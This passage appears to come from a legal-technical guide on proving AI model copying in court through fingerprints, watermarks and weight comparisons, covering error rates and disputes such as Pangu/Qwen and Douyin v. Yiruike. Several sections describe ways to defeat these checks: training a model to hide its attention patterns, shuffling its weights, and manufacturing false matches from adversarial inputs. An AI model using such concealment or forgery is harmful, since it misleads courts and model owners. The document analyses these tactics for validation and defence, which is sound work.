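The most resistant scheme trains the model to write watermarked text on one subject, such as health. After the attack, 35% of its replies still had a p-value below 0.01. Only about 1% of an unrelated model's replies should fall below that threshold, so an examiner who combined 100 independent replies would have very strong evidence even though most individual replies missed it. The attack also reduced the model's usefulness by 8%.

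These attacks changed or withheld the model's replies but did not alter its weights, so running the weights directly could restore the evidence. Nasery and colleagues did not test attacks on weight comparisons.

In a small experiment with one pair of Gemma 2 models, Zhang and colleagues trained the suspect model to hide its attention pattern on sentences that the defendant had seen. The similarity on those sentences fell from 0.992 to as low as 0.738, but on new sentences it stayed at 0.988 or higher. An expert who uses this method should therefore keep some test sentences secret from the defendant. The training was brief, so a defendant with more time might hide the pattern better.

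### When alteration causes a false match

Ordinary fine-tuning moves a model away from its ancestor, but it is unlikely to move an unrelated model's weights toward those of the accuser's model. Alteration therefore usually causes tests to miss real derivations, not report false ones. Training one model to imitate another is an important exception, because it can produce false matches in tests that compare behavior or internal signals.

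FuseLLM-7B began as Llama 2 and was trained on the combined predictions of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. It took no weights from OpenLLaMA or MPT, and a direct comparison of weights correctly found similarities of only 0.02 and zero. AttnDiff, however, gave scores of 0.80 and 0.79. AttnDiff's developers count these scores as successes, as do Zhang and colleagues, who developed REEF and treat all the models behind such a combination as sources. In a case about copied weights, the scores would be false positives.

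The AttnDiff figures also have a problem. The score is the cosine of an angle, so two models that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. FuseLLM's scores of 0.996 with Llama 2 and 0.79 with MPT imply a score of at least 0.73 between Llama 2 and MPT, but the same study reports 0.22. An opposing expert would certainly ask whether the researchers used different sentences for the two comparisons, as they may have.

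A false match can also be deliberate. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) trained weaker models to pass as stronger ones in query tests. A provider would most likely do this to sell a cheap model as an expensive one, but a dishonest accuser could also train its own model to resemble the defendant's. A dated hash of the accuser's model weights guards against this if it predates the release of the defendant's model.

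The most common danger may be the choice of threshold. An expert who lowers it to catch heavily altered descendants will also flag more unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.9, AttnDiff missed 8 of 36 related models and flagged none of the 33 unrelated ones. At 0.25, it found all 36 but also flagged 8 unrelated ones, a false-positive rate of 24%.

### What a negative result means

In the LeaFBench figures, MET at the 1% threshold finds no match for 99% of unrelated models, but also for 64% of derived ones. A failure to find a match is therefore only about 1.5 times as probable if the model is unrelated as if it is derived, which makes it very weak evidence for the defendant. A match is about 36 times as probable if the model is derived as if it is unrelated.

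The same calculation gives a different answer for weight comparisons. HuRef misses about 6% of derived models, so a negative result is about 17 times as probable for an unrelated model as for a derived one. For PDF, it is more than 100 times as probable. If the defendant made only ordinary changes, a negative result from a good weight comparison is substantial evidence that the defendant didn't copy the weights.

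These ratios don't apply to a model that somebody has deliberately disguised. Rearranging the weights can defeat HuRef, so a defendant who relies on a negative HuRef result should also use activation matching. Failing to find a planted mark means little unless the accuser has already measured how often the mark survives similar changes.

An expert also has to distinguish a negative result from a failed comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir tested SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had enlarged a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool can't yet align models with different numbers of layers, so it returned "no match" with a note that the layer counts differed. A lawyer who quoted only the "no match" would present a limitation of the software as evidence that SOLAR was not derived from the smaller model.

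### Whether concealment is evidence

American courts often let a jury treat a person's attempt to hide something as circumstantial evidence that they knew they had done wrong. An accuser might argue the same about a developer who disguised a model. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the combination of low direct similarity and high similarity on a measure that ignores rearrangement is itself informative. Shuffling a model's hidden units doesn't improve its answers, so a developer would need some other reason to do it.

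Some of these patterns have innocent explanations. The standard program that converts Llama-type models to GGUF, a popular file format, reorders part of the attention weights. Companies use filters that reject gibberish prompts to stop people from bypassing a model's safety rules, and these filters can also block planted marks. The accuser therefore needs evidence of purpose, such as an engineer's message about hiding the model's origin or a change made just after the accuser's first letter.

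Proof of concealment doesn't establish what the defendant was hiding, which could have been distillation, pirated training data or a different company's model. Concealment can support a match, help show that the copying was knowing and explain why a test found nothing, but it can't identify the source model by itself.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, if that party had a duty to preserve it and intended to deprive the other side of it. Deleting the original checkpoints after receiving a preservation demand could meet those conditions, but shuffling a model's weights two years before anyone expected a lawsuit generally would not.

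## Working out the false-positive rate and the strength of a match

When a test shows a match, the court needs to know how often it would also show one for a model unrelated to the accuser's. Experts often give a p-value instead, which is usually much smaller.

### What a p-value leaves out

The meaning of a p-value depends on its null hypothesis. In Nikolić and colleagues' next-token test, the null hypothesis is that the suspect model agrees with the source model no more often than with a control model. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the test wrongly rejects that hypothesis at most 5% of the time. It may still wrongly flag more than 5% of unrelated models as derived, because an unrelated model can agree with the source model more than with any control, as happened with the two Pythia models.

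Nikolić and colleagues separate errors that statistics can control from those it can't. A stricter threshold reduces false positives caused by chance, and more prompts reduce missed matches. The remaining errors come from two assumptions. The first is that unusual similarity means derivation, but two companies might independently build medical diagnosis models that give similar answers because the subject leaves little room for variation. The second is that the control models show how much similarity is normal. Controls of the wrong type set this baseline too low, while controls that derive from the source model set it too high and hide real derivation. The researchers have no formula for these errors and say that only experiments can measure them.

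Comparisons of internal signals can also give high scores to unrelated models. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, applied REEF to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which come from different companies, and got scores above 0.8 for some early layers. *FNF* reports consistently high scores between unrelated models on CKA, the measure REEF uses.

As with planted marks, a p-value can also be wrong because the individual results aren't independent. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) describes a test that generates prefixes, pieces of text placed before a prompt, and calculates a p-value assuming the prefixes are independent. Prefixes of length 50 were about as similar to one another as random ones, but those of length 10 or 20 were slightly more similar, which could make the p-value too small.

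An expert should therefore state the null hypothesis along with the number. If a permutation test gives a p-value of one in a million, the expert could fairly say, "If the two companies drew their starting weights separately, a match this close would arise by chance about once in a million comparisons."

### What a clean record proves

An expert can measure the false-positive rate directly by running the test on models known to be unrelated and counting the errors. Zero errors doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 100 trials the bound is 2.95%, because a test with that error rate would still make no errors one time in 20. The approximation 3/*n* gives almost the same answer.

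The table applies this formula to results from four of the weight-access tests, treating every pair as independent.

| Test | Unrelated pairs, none flagged | Upper bound on false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttnDiff, threshold 0.9 | 33 | 8.7% |
| AWM | 90 | 3.3% |
| modelDNA | 107 | 2.8% |
| Activation matching, very strict threshold | 141 | 2.1% |

One false positive in 100 trials would raise the upper bound on the false-positive rate from 2.95% to 4.7%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, an expert needs 299 trials without a false positive. To support a claim that it is below one in a million, the expert would need about three million such trials.

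The real bounds are probably higher than those in the table because the pairs reuse the same models. The 141 pairs for activation matching come from six starting points, which make only 15 combinations. If each combination counts as one trial, the upper bound rises from 2.1% to 18%, and the right figure is probably between the two. Developers who choose a threshold after seeing the scores also make their method look more accurate than it would be on new models.

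A mathematical guarantee can reduce the number of trials needed. Nasery and colleagues checked their planted marks against 14 unmarked public models from different lineages. Even if none of the 14 produced a false match, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 19%. But because they drew each secret reply at random, the record of that draw is better evidence than the 14 controls.

### A threshold set from control models

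*The Shape of Ownership* shows how an expert might turn an upper bound into a threshold. Its method trains a model to use secret sentence structures when it states conclusions on one subject, such as medicine. The examiner sends 100 ordinary questions on that subject, and software checks whether each conclusion uses one of the structures.

The researchers used unmarked models to estimate how often a single reply would match by accident, and took 2.95% as the upper bound. This is exactly the bound that zero matches in 100 replies would give. They wanted to wrongly flag no more than one unmarked model in 1,000, so they calculated the threshold as

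*Mp*₀ + √((*M*/2) × ln(1/*α*)),

where *M* is the number of questions, *p*₀ is the bound for one reply and *α* is the target rate for whole models. With 100 questions, the first part is 2.95 and the second is 18.6. The total is 21.5, which rounds up to 22.

This formula gives a cautious threshold. If unmarked models really matched 2.95% of the time and their replies were independent, a threshold of 10 would be enough. The extra margin is useful because another unmarked model might use the same sentence structures more often. A model that used them in 10% of its replies would reach 22 matches in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. But one that used them in 20%, perhaps because it learned from medical notes with a standard format, would reach 22 about a third of the time.

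The target of one in 1,000 therefore holds only if the 2.95% bound applies to the defendant's model. The method flagged none of the three unmarked models in the main comparison, but that result alone would leave an upper bound of 63% on the share of unmarked models it flags. Sending 100 questions to a model reveals a lot about that model but little about how much models differ from one another.

### Base rates

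A court can't work out the probability that a particular match is correct from the false-positive rate alone, even if that rate is accurate. That probability also depends on how common derivation was among the models tested (the base rate).

Suppose a test finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 6.4% of unrelated ones. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 pairs.

| Pairs that are really related | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
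|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,250 | 320 | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 850 | 576 | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 85 | 634 | 12% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. If only one pair in 100 is related, most matches are false because there are so many more unrelated pairs to make mistakes on. So an expert who cites a test's published precision, such as the 90 to 95% that Nikolić and colleagues report, has to explain why they expect derivation to be about as common among accused models as it was in the benchmark.

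The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that two models match if they are unrelated with the chance that they are unrelated if they match. An accuser's lawyer might tell the jury that only 6.4% of unrelated models would match, so there is a 93.6% chance that this model is derived. In the last row of the table, the chance that the model is derived is actually 12%.

Defense lawyers can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a match is worthless because 634 unrelated models would also match. The match raised the chance that a given pair was related from 1% to 12%. If other evidence had already put the chance of derivation at 50%, the same match would raise it to 93%.

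### Reporting a likelihood ratio

An expert can avoid both mistakes by reporting a likelihood ratio, as the DNA analysts did in *Gissantaner*. For a match on the test above, the ratio is 0.85/0.064, or about 13. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 13 to 99, which is the 12% probability in the table. The jury decides what the odds were before the test.

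The number of control models limits how large a ratio an expert can justify from experiments alone. If a test finds 85% of derived models and has no false positives in 100 independent trials, a cautious ratio divides 0.85 by the upper bound on the false-positive rate, 0.0295, which gives about 29. Activation matching found every related pair in its experiments, so with an upper bound of 2.1% its ratio would be just under 50. That is good evidence, but far weaker than the formula's p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁸ would imply. The permutation test can justify a larger ratio because a proof supports it, but ordinary mistakes still set a limit. If a laboratory mixes up its files in one test out of 10,000, the ratio can't go above 10,000, however small the p-value is.

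The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from the actual score or only from the fact that the score passed a threshold. At AttnDiff's lower threshold of 0.25, a match was about four times as probable for a related model as for an unrelated one. However, 8 of the 36 related models and 8 of the 33 unrelated ones scored between 0.25 and 0.9. For a suspect model in that range, the ratio is (8/36)/(8/33), or 0.92. Its score would count as a match but would be no evidence of derivation.

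The expert must also state the alternative to the accuser's explanation. A close match between two models' weights may be far more probable if one derives from the other than if their developers started separately. If the alternative is that both started from the same public model, the match may be about equally probable under either explanation. A usable report might read: "This score is about 29 times as probable if the defendant's model was built from the plaintiff's as if it was trained separately on similar data. I have not calculated how probable the score would be if both models were built from the same earlier model."

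### Searching many models

A company that suspects copying may test hundreds of public models and sue over the closest match. At a false-positive rate of 6.4%, testing 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 64 false matches. Even at 1%, it would produce about ten. The jury would hear about only one of them and might see it as a surprising coincidence that needs explaining.

Nikolić and colleagues describe a similar problem when an expert compares one suspect model with many possible parents. Testing each parent separately would require a stricter limit. Their procedure instead finds the closest candidate, then checks it against every other candidate and control.

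An accuser that found its suspect by searching many models should disclose how many it tested and repeat the test on that suspect with new prompts. A second round would remove all but about four of the 64 false matches if they were due to chance, but most would match again if they were due to shared training data, so the accuser still needs suitable controls. An expert who tries several similarity measures and reports only the most striking result also makes a false match more likely.

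### The Pangu dispute

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei, in a paper posted on GitHub, of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller Alibaba model. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models and concluded that Huawei had upcycled the Alibaba model.

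They calculated the correlation as follows:

- In each layer, they took four tables of attention weights, known as query, key, value and output, and measured the standard deviation of the weights in each table, which is how widely they vary.
- This gave four lists of numbers for each model, with one number per layer.
- They rescaled each list to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
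- They calculated the correlation between each of Pangu's lists and the matching list from Qwen, then averaged the four results.

The correlations were 0.867 for the query weights, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output.

This measure, which other researchers call PDF, discards almost everything about the weights. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the method reduces its 14 billion weights to 192 numbers. If the standard deviations in four layers are 0.020, 0.022, 0.025 and 0.030 in one model, and 0.010, 0.011, 0.0125 and 0.015 in another, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the models might share no weights.

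Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusation also cited an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that some basic components drew on open-source code, as is normal in the industry, and that it had followed the licenses and marked the copyright (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*; zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). Somebody deleted the accusation from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy in the Wayback Machine (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*).

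According to zhangxinyue, some commenters objected that standard deviations can't establish that two models are related. The accusers' own figures partly support this objection. Most of the other pairs of models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, but pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to as high as 0.9, which is close to Pangu's 0.927. A high correlation might therefore come from a similar training recipe.

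These figures also show why an ordinary p-value would mislead here. For two lists of 48 independent numbers, the textbook formula gives a correlation of 0.5 a p-value of about 0.0003, but 0.5 was a typical score for two different models in this study. The formula's assumptions don't hold because neighboring layers resemble each other and many models have similar trends from their first layer to their last.

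The controls were limited too. The main comparison covered 12 models, or 66 pairs. Even if 60 of those pairs had been independent comparisons of unrelated models and none had reached 0.927, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be about 5%. In fact, nine of the 14 models the paper lists came from the Qwen family. Yoon and colleagues call the probability of such a match arising independently "extremely low" but don't calculate it.

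The pattern survived in two known descendants, NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a small dense model. The Qwen result shows that the measure can detect upcycling, but not how often it reports upcycling that didn't happen.

The measure had strong results on LeaFBench, but Chen and colleagues found an overlap that is a problem for the accusers. Scores for pairs of independently trained models and pairs from the same series overlapped substantially around 0.92, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. In both kinds of pair, neither model derives from the other, so scores in that region don't prove derivation. Chen and colleagues also found that models built from a common base scored high, as the accusers would expect.

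Zhang's study in August 2025 provided stronger evidence by comparing the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Zhang found 101,486 tokens that the two models' vocabularies share and calculated the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. Some rotation might fit fairly well even if the models are unrelated, because they may arrange words in similar ways, but there is no reason for that rotation to simply reorder the positions in the lists. If one model inherited its embeddings from the other, the rotation should simply reorder the positions or leave the lists unchanged.

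The embeddings have 5,120 positions, so a perfect reordering would score 5,120. By Zhang's formula, unrelated models would almost never score above about 280. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862. The formula for the p-value is

*p* ≤ *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2),

where *n* is the number of positions and *c* is the score. The factor *n*! allows for the search through every possible order. The result was about 10⁻³²²²³⁷³. Zhang found similarly strong matches in the attention weights and in other parts of the model, and concluded that Pangu reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison itself is the same in both directions, but Alibaba had released its model about nine months before Huawei did.

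An expert should not present that p-value as the chance of a mistake. Zhang describes the formula as a coarse estimate and warns that rounding errors could make the true value much larger, though still highly significant. The study found no significant match between unrelated public models, but it compared only three pairs, which is too few to establish an error rate.

Even so, this is much better evidence than the 0.927 correlation, because a shared training recipe doesn't explain it. Zhang trained small models on the same data from different random starting weights and found no match between them. If the case went to court, the accuser should rely on this kind of comparison, have an independent expert repeat it and ask for Huawei's earliest checkpoints. Huawei would need to explain why the two models' embeddings match, which a general denial doesn't do.

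### Manufactured matches

The error rates above hold only if the accuser is honest. To make their false claims with image classifiers, Liu and colleagues used adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. The accuser registers, as its own model's fingerprint, inputs that fool many separately trained models, and later shows that the defendant's model makes the same mistakes.

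The attack also worked against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service. Designers of ownership tests had mostly worried about guilty defendants trying to escape detection. Liu and colleagues argue that stopping false claims of this kind is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that work on several models, which is itself difficult.

*FIT-Print* reports similar results for three tests that compare models' outputs. After the attack, independent models were about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. As a remedy, the paper proposes a targeted fingerprint, which has to produce a result fixed in advance. This leaves the accuser less freedom than a test that counts any agreement between the two models.

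The same problem can arise by accident. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* reports that its software sometimes produced prefixes that worked on unrelated models too. Including an unrelated model while creating the prefixes reduced this risk.

Testing control models will usually expose inputs of this kind, but it won't reveal that an accuser chose prompts to fit one defendant. Suppose an unrelated suspect model agrees with the source model on 33% of 10,000 prompts. The accuser can pick 1,000 of the roughly 3,300 prompts on which the two models agreed and report a perfect match. On those prompts, the controls would agree with the suspect model only about as often as usual, which would make the match look even more convincing.

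To prevent this, a neutral examiner can draw new prompts after the accuser has committed to a method. If a test needs specially built inputs, the examiner can build them from the source model, without access to the suspect model, and then try them on control models the accuser has never seen.

### What a validation study would need

A study fit for court would test one fixed version of the method, including its prompts, software and threshold. If the developers change any of these after seeing the results, they need to test the changed version on new models.

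Unrelated models of similar design are the most important part. Comparing Llama with Qwen is easier than comparing two coding models that learned from the same data and the same teacher. The study should report separate error rates for at least these groups:

- models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights;
- different-sized models that one company trained separately with the same recipe;
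- models that learned from the same teacher but took no weights from it or from each other;
- models that two developers fine-tuned separately from the same public model.

The last group needs its own category because its models are related even though none derives from another. Flagging them is correct if the test is meant only to detect shared ancestry, but it is a false positive if the test is meant to identify the parent.

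Zhang's experiment with small models is a good starting point. It trained four models of 291 million weights each, one for each combination of two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even when their data differed, while models with the same data but different starting weights didn't. The experiment therefore separates the effect of starting weights from the effect of data, which public models rarely allow. Repeating it with much larger models would be expensive, and small models may not be a reliable substitute, since Yoon and colleagues warn that their measure may not work on models with fewer than a billion weights.

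The number of independent models matters more than the number of pairs they form. One of Nikolić and colleagues' benchmarks had 57 starting models, which make 1,596 pairs. In a lawsuit, however, the source model is fixed, and the court wants to know how often unrelated models match it. Finding no false positives when comparing it with 57 independent models would put an upper bound of about 5% on the false-positive rate. The accuser should run this comparison with its own model, because a test can be less accurate for some source models than for others.

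The test should also be blind. An outside organization would prepare the models, remove their names and give the examiner coded files or anonymous access. The examiner shouldn't know how many pairs are related and should submit every answer before seeing the key. People who didn't design the test should choose how to alter the derived models, including some changes meant to hide their origin.

Several laboratories with no stake in the method should then test the same files, as PCAST wanted for DNA software. If they get different answers, the method depends too much on the person using it. The defendant's expert should be able to add unrelated models to the set, especially ones that resemble the defendant's product.

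The report should include inconclusive results, since leaving them out can change the apparent error rate. Suppose an examiner tests 100 unrelated pairs, calls 5 of them matches, clears 50 and can't decide on 45. The false-positive rate is 5% of all pairs but about 9% of the 55 the examiner decided, and a court should see both figures. The report should also list every individual score, so that another expert can calculate the likelihood ratio for the score in the case.

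## Combining a match with other evidence of copying

In disputes over copied maps, songs and software, witnesses to the copying are rare, so judges and juries usually infer it. They ask whether the defendant had access to the original, whether the two works are more alike than coincidence would explain, and whether the defendant can show that it made its version independently. A fingerprint or watermark is evidence of similarity, so the accuser needs separate evidence of access.

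What counts as access depends on how the developer released the source model. Anyone can download a public model, so proving access to one is easy but adds little. A company that offers its model only through an API lets users see the replies but not the weights. If a suspect model's weights match those of such a model, the accuser still has to explain how the weights got out, perhaps through a leak, a break-in or an employee. If the accuser can't, the court should take more seriously the possibility that both models came from the same public ancestor.

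### Douyin v. Yiruike

On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court applied this reasoning to two AI models that turned photographs of people into cartoons. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, had introduced its cartoon effect on June 15, 2020. B612, a camera app run by Yiruike, introduced a similar one seven weeks later.

Douyin had hired artists to draw cartoon versions of more than 50,000 photographs, according to a commentary in *人工智能3.0*, a collection of essays on AI from the law firm Zhong Lun. Douyin then used the pairs of photographs and drawings to train a modified version of CycleGAN, a published design for converting one type of image into another. Both companies could legitimately have started from CycleGAN because it was public, so the court needed to know whether their models also shared what Douyin had added.

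According to the Beijing High Court's account in 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook published by a city government office, the judge had technical experts compare the two models. They found close matches in the structure, image resolution, activation functions (formulas that determine how strongly each unit responds) and data in the convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns. The cartoons had the same style and even the same flaws. Other companies' cartoon effects gave clearly different results on the same photographs, so the court had an informal set of controls. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reproduces one such comparison, with Baidu's version next to the other two.

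These matches aren't equally strong evidence. An engineer could choose the same resolution and activation functions after reading the same papers, but two separate training runs wouldn't produce nearly the same numbers in the convolutional layers. The experts also said that Douyin's model differed noticeably in structure from others of its type, and that the two companies were unlikely to have designed such similar models independently.

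On access, Zhong Lun reports expert evidence that a technician could extract Douyin's model from the app and decrypt it, so Yiruike didn't need a leak or an insider. The commentary suggests that Douyin was therefore wise not to sue over trade secrets, because Yiruike could have answered that it had lawfully reverse-engineered a public product.

Yiruike argued that an outside company had developed its effect independently. The judge told Yiruike that it had to prove this, but it never produced adequate records of the development, training data or tuning. According to the translated summary in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the appeals court found it "highly probable" that Yiruike had directly used Douyin's structure and parameters, and held that Yiruike had to bear the consequences of not producing the evidence.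 High probability is the usual standard of proof in Chinese civil cases, and lawyers generally consider it stricter than the American "more likely than not".

Douyin asked for more than 5 million yuan. The trial court found unfair competition and awarded 1.5 million in damages and 100,000 in costs, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

Neither the casebook nor Zhong Lun's commentary mentions an error rate or a numerical threshold for a match. This may not have mattered if the numbers in the layers really were almost identical. But in a dispute over a correlation like the 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen, an expert who called separate development "unlikely" would need measurements from control models to support that opinion. The Beijing casebook warns that companies can lawfully arrive at similar models by building on public technology.

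An American judge would be less willing to make the defendant prove that it didn't copy. In July 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million trade-secret verdict against XP Power because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered (Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*). That is a different issue from independent development, but an American accuser also has to persuade the jury that the defendant copied. A defendant with no training records can still lose, because the jury may find a match more convincing if nobody offers another explanation for it.

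### Shared mistakes

Two people working separately may well reach the same right answer, but they are much less likely to make the same odd mistake, so American courts have long treated shared errors as evidence of copying. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers, and four of them appeared in a rival's directory. The listings were in effect a watermark, and they revealed the copying. The rival still won in the Supreme Court because copyright doesn't protect bare telephone listings.

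Autodesk, which makes the design program AutoCAD, used accidental errors in the same way when it sued the Chinese company ZWSOFT in 2014. It alleged in *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* that ZWSOFT's program reproduced AutoCAD's bugs and quirks along with its commands, and sometimes behaved in ways that independently written code would not. In 2015 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. The parties later settled, so the ruling shows only that shared bugs can make an accusation of copying plausible enough for a case to proceed.

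The Llama3-V dispute involved closely similar evidence. The developers of the original model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, had trained it to read characters on ancient bamboo strips, using unpublished images. Llama3-V could read the characters too. The developers reported that the two models gave the same answer on 87% of 1,000 images and made many of the same mistakes, while other models built on Llama 3, which served as controls, never agreed with one another. Because the training images were unpublished, it was hard to believe that Llama3-V had learned the skill independently.

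Most mistakes by language models are weaker evidence than this, because unrelated models often repeat the same popular misconceptions. An expert who relies on shared errors should count how many the control models also make.

### xAI v. OpenAI

An American accuser can also lose before anyone compares the models. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025 after eight xAI engineers and executives left to work there, alleging that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to revise it. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that possessing a trade secret isn't in itself misappropriation in California, and courts there don't assume that people who take a similar job with a competitor will use their old employer's secrets. xAI had to show what OpenAI itself had done,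 but the judge wrote that it instead pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

xAI asked for six months to investigate. The judge refused, saying that it should have investigated the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

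By the end, xAI's case had narrowed to the allegation that a former engineer, Xuechen Li, had revealed its methods for training Grok 4 in a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters and engineers, with a slide marked "confidential". On June 15 the judge dismissed the case again, this time without permission to revise it. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) gives two reasons. xAI had not alleged enough to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that it was hearing trade secrets. And even if Li did reveal them, acquiring a trade secret requires some action by the recipient, not just passive receipt.

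xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit, reported on July 13 in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The same day, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI should never have brought the claim.

Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the dismissal left open how xAI could have proved that a stolen file or method had shaped OpenAI's models. A weight comparison probably wouldn't have helped, because xAI's complaint was about code and training methods, which a company can use without copying any weights. The evidence would more likely be in OpenAI's code, experiment records and internal messages, which xAI could obtain only if the court let its complaint proceed.

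This creates a problem for accusers who do suspect that someone copied their weights. They usually need a court order to inspect a private model, but they have to make a plausible case to get one. A query test could supply some of the facts they need for that case. The test would need good controls, because a plaintiff facing an equally plausible innocent explanation has to allege facts that tend to rule it out. If shared training data would explain the match just as well, the court may still dismiss the complaint.

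Details about how the defendant got the material can matter more. On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in the same federal district. Mondaq contrasts xAI's allegation of passive receipt with Apple's claim that a former engineer kept a company laptop, exploited a login bug and downloaded dozens of confidential files. Equally specific evidence of how its weights left the company would help an accuser with a suspicious match.

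### Logs, testimony and leftover names

In distillation cases, much of the evidence is on the accuser's own servers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and said it had linked accounts to them through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

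To prove distillation from such logs, an accuser has to establish several separate facts:

- the same person or group controlled the accounts;
- that person or group was working for the defendant;
- the defendant kept the replies and put them in its training data;
- the defendant used that data to train the model in dispute.

The logs are direct evidence only of the requests and replies, although account and payment details may help identify who sent the requests. A company might send 150,000 prompts to compare a rival's model with its own. It would have more trouble explaining 13 million prompts as a comparison, especially if they asked for detailed reasoning on the same kinds of task. Proving the last two facts usually requires the defendant's training files, which the accuser can search for exact copies of the replies it logged. Because services delete old logs, an accuser should preserve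 the relevant ones as soon as it suspects distillation.

An admission can replace much of this work. In 2026 Elon Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. American courts can usually admit such a statement by a chief executive against the company, and interpreting it doesn't require an error rate. But "distilled" can mean anything from training on millions of replies to using a rival's model to grade a few answers. A lawyer should ask which of the defendant's models the admission covers, when the training took place and how many replies the company used. Musk's testimony concerns learning from outputs, so it wouldn't support a claim that xAI had copied OpenAI's weights.

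A shared tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is another possible clue. An accuser can sometimes detect one without seeing the model's files, because many services report how many tokens each request used. If the counts agree on thousands of unusual strings, the two services probably use the same tokenizer. But many companies reuse public tokenizers, and a company can take a tokenizer without taking any weights. Sharing a custom tokenizer that its owner never published would be much better evidence, particularly if it contains strange tokens left over from the owner's data.

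Leftover names can also be evidence of copying. In a case about industrial compressors, the Supreme People's Court of China considered documents supplied with the defendants' products. The codes for the impellers, the rotating parts that drive the gas, followed the plaintiffs' naming conventions, and the defendants couldn't reasonably explain why. Along with earlier admissions and evidence collected by the police and market regulators, this helped the plaintiffs win about 166 million yuan, according to China IP Law Update. In a model dispute, similar evidence might be a private project name in a configuration file or an odd internal label for a layer. Unrelated projects often share names from public software, so an expert should first check whether the name appears in any public code.

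Employee records can show that a defendant had access to the plaintiff's model. In *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, the lawyers 吴 and 郑 (2026) discuss a Chinese trade-secret case about a recommendation algorithm in which some of the defendant's developers had also worked for the plaintiff. Similar overlaps are common in AI, where a few thousand researchers move between the same companies. A record showing that someone downloaded the weight files a week before resigning is much stronger evidence of access than a résumé showing that they worked there.

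An employee's move can also lead to an innocent match, because the employee may use a similar training recipe at the new company, and some weight tests give high scores to models with similar recipes. Jurors may then think that the score and the evidence of access confirm each other, even though the same lawful job change produced both. To rule this out, the expert should use a test in which a shared recipe alone can't produce a match, such as the permutation test.

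### Proving independent training

A company that trained its own model should have plenty of evidence that it did. The most useful records are the random seed, the training code, the order of the data, the training logs and checkpoints from throughout the run. An expert can regenerate the starting weights from the seed and the original software, then check whether they match the first checkpoint.

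The expert can also run the accuser's tests on the defendant's checkpoints. If the defendant's model was trained from those starting weights, it should still match its early checkpoints in a permutation test, and those checkpoints shouldn't match the accuser's model. If the records begin with a checkpoint that is already good at answering questions, the defendant still has to explain where that checkpoint came from.

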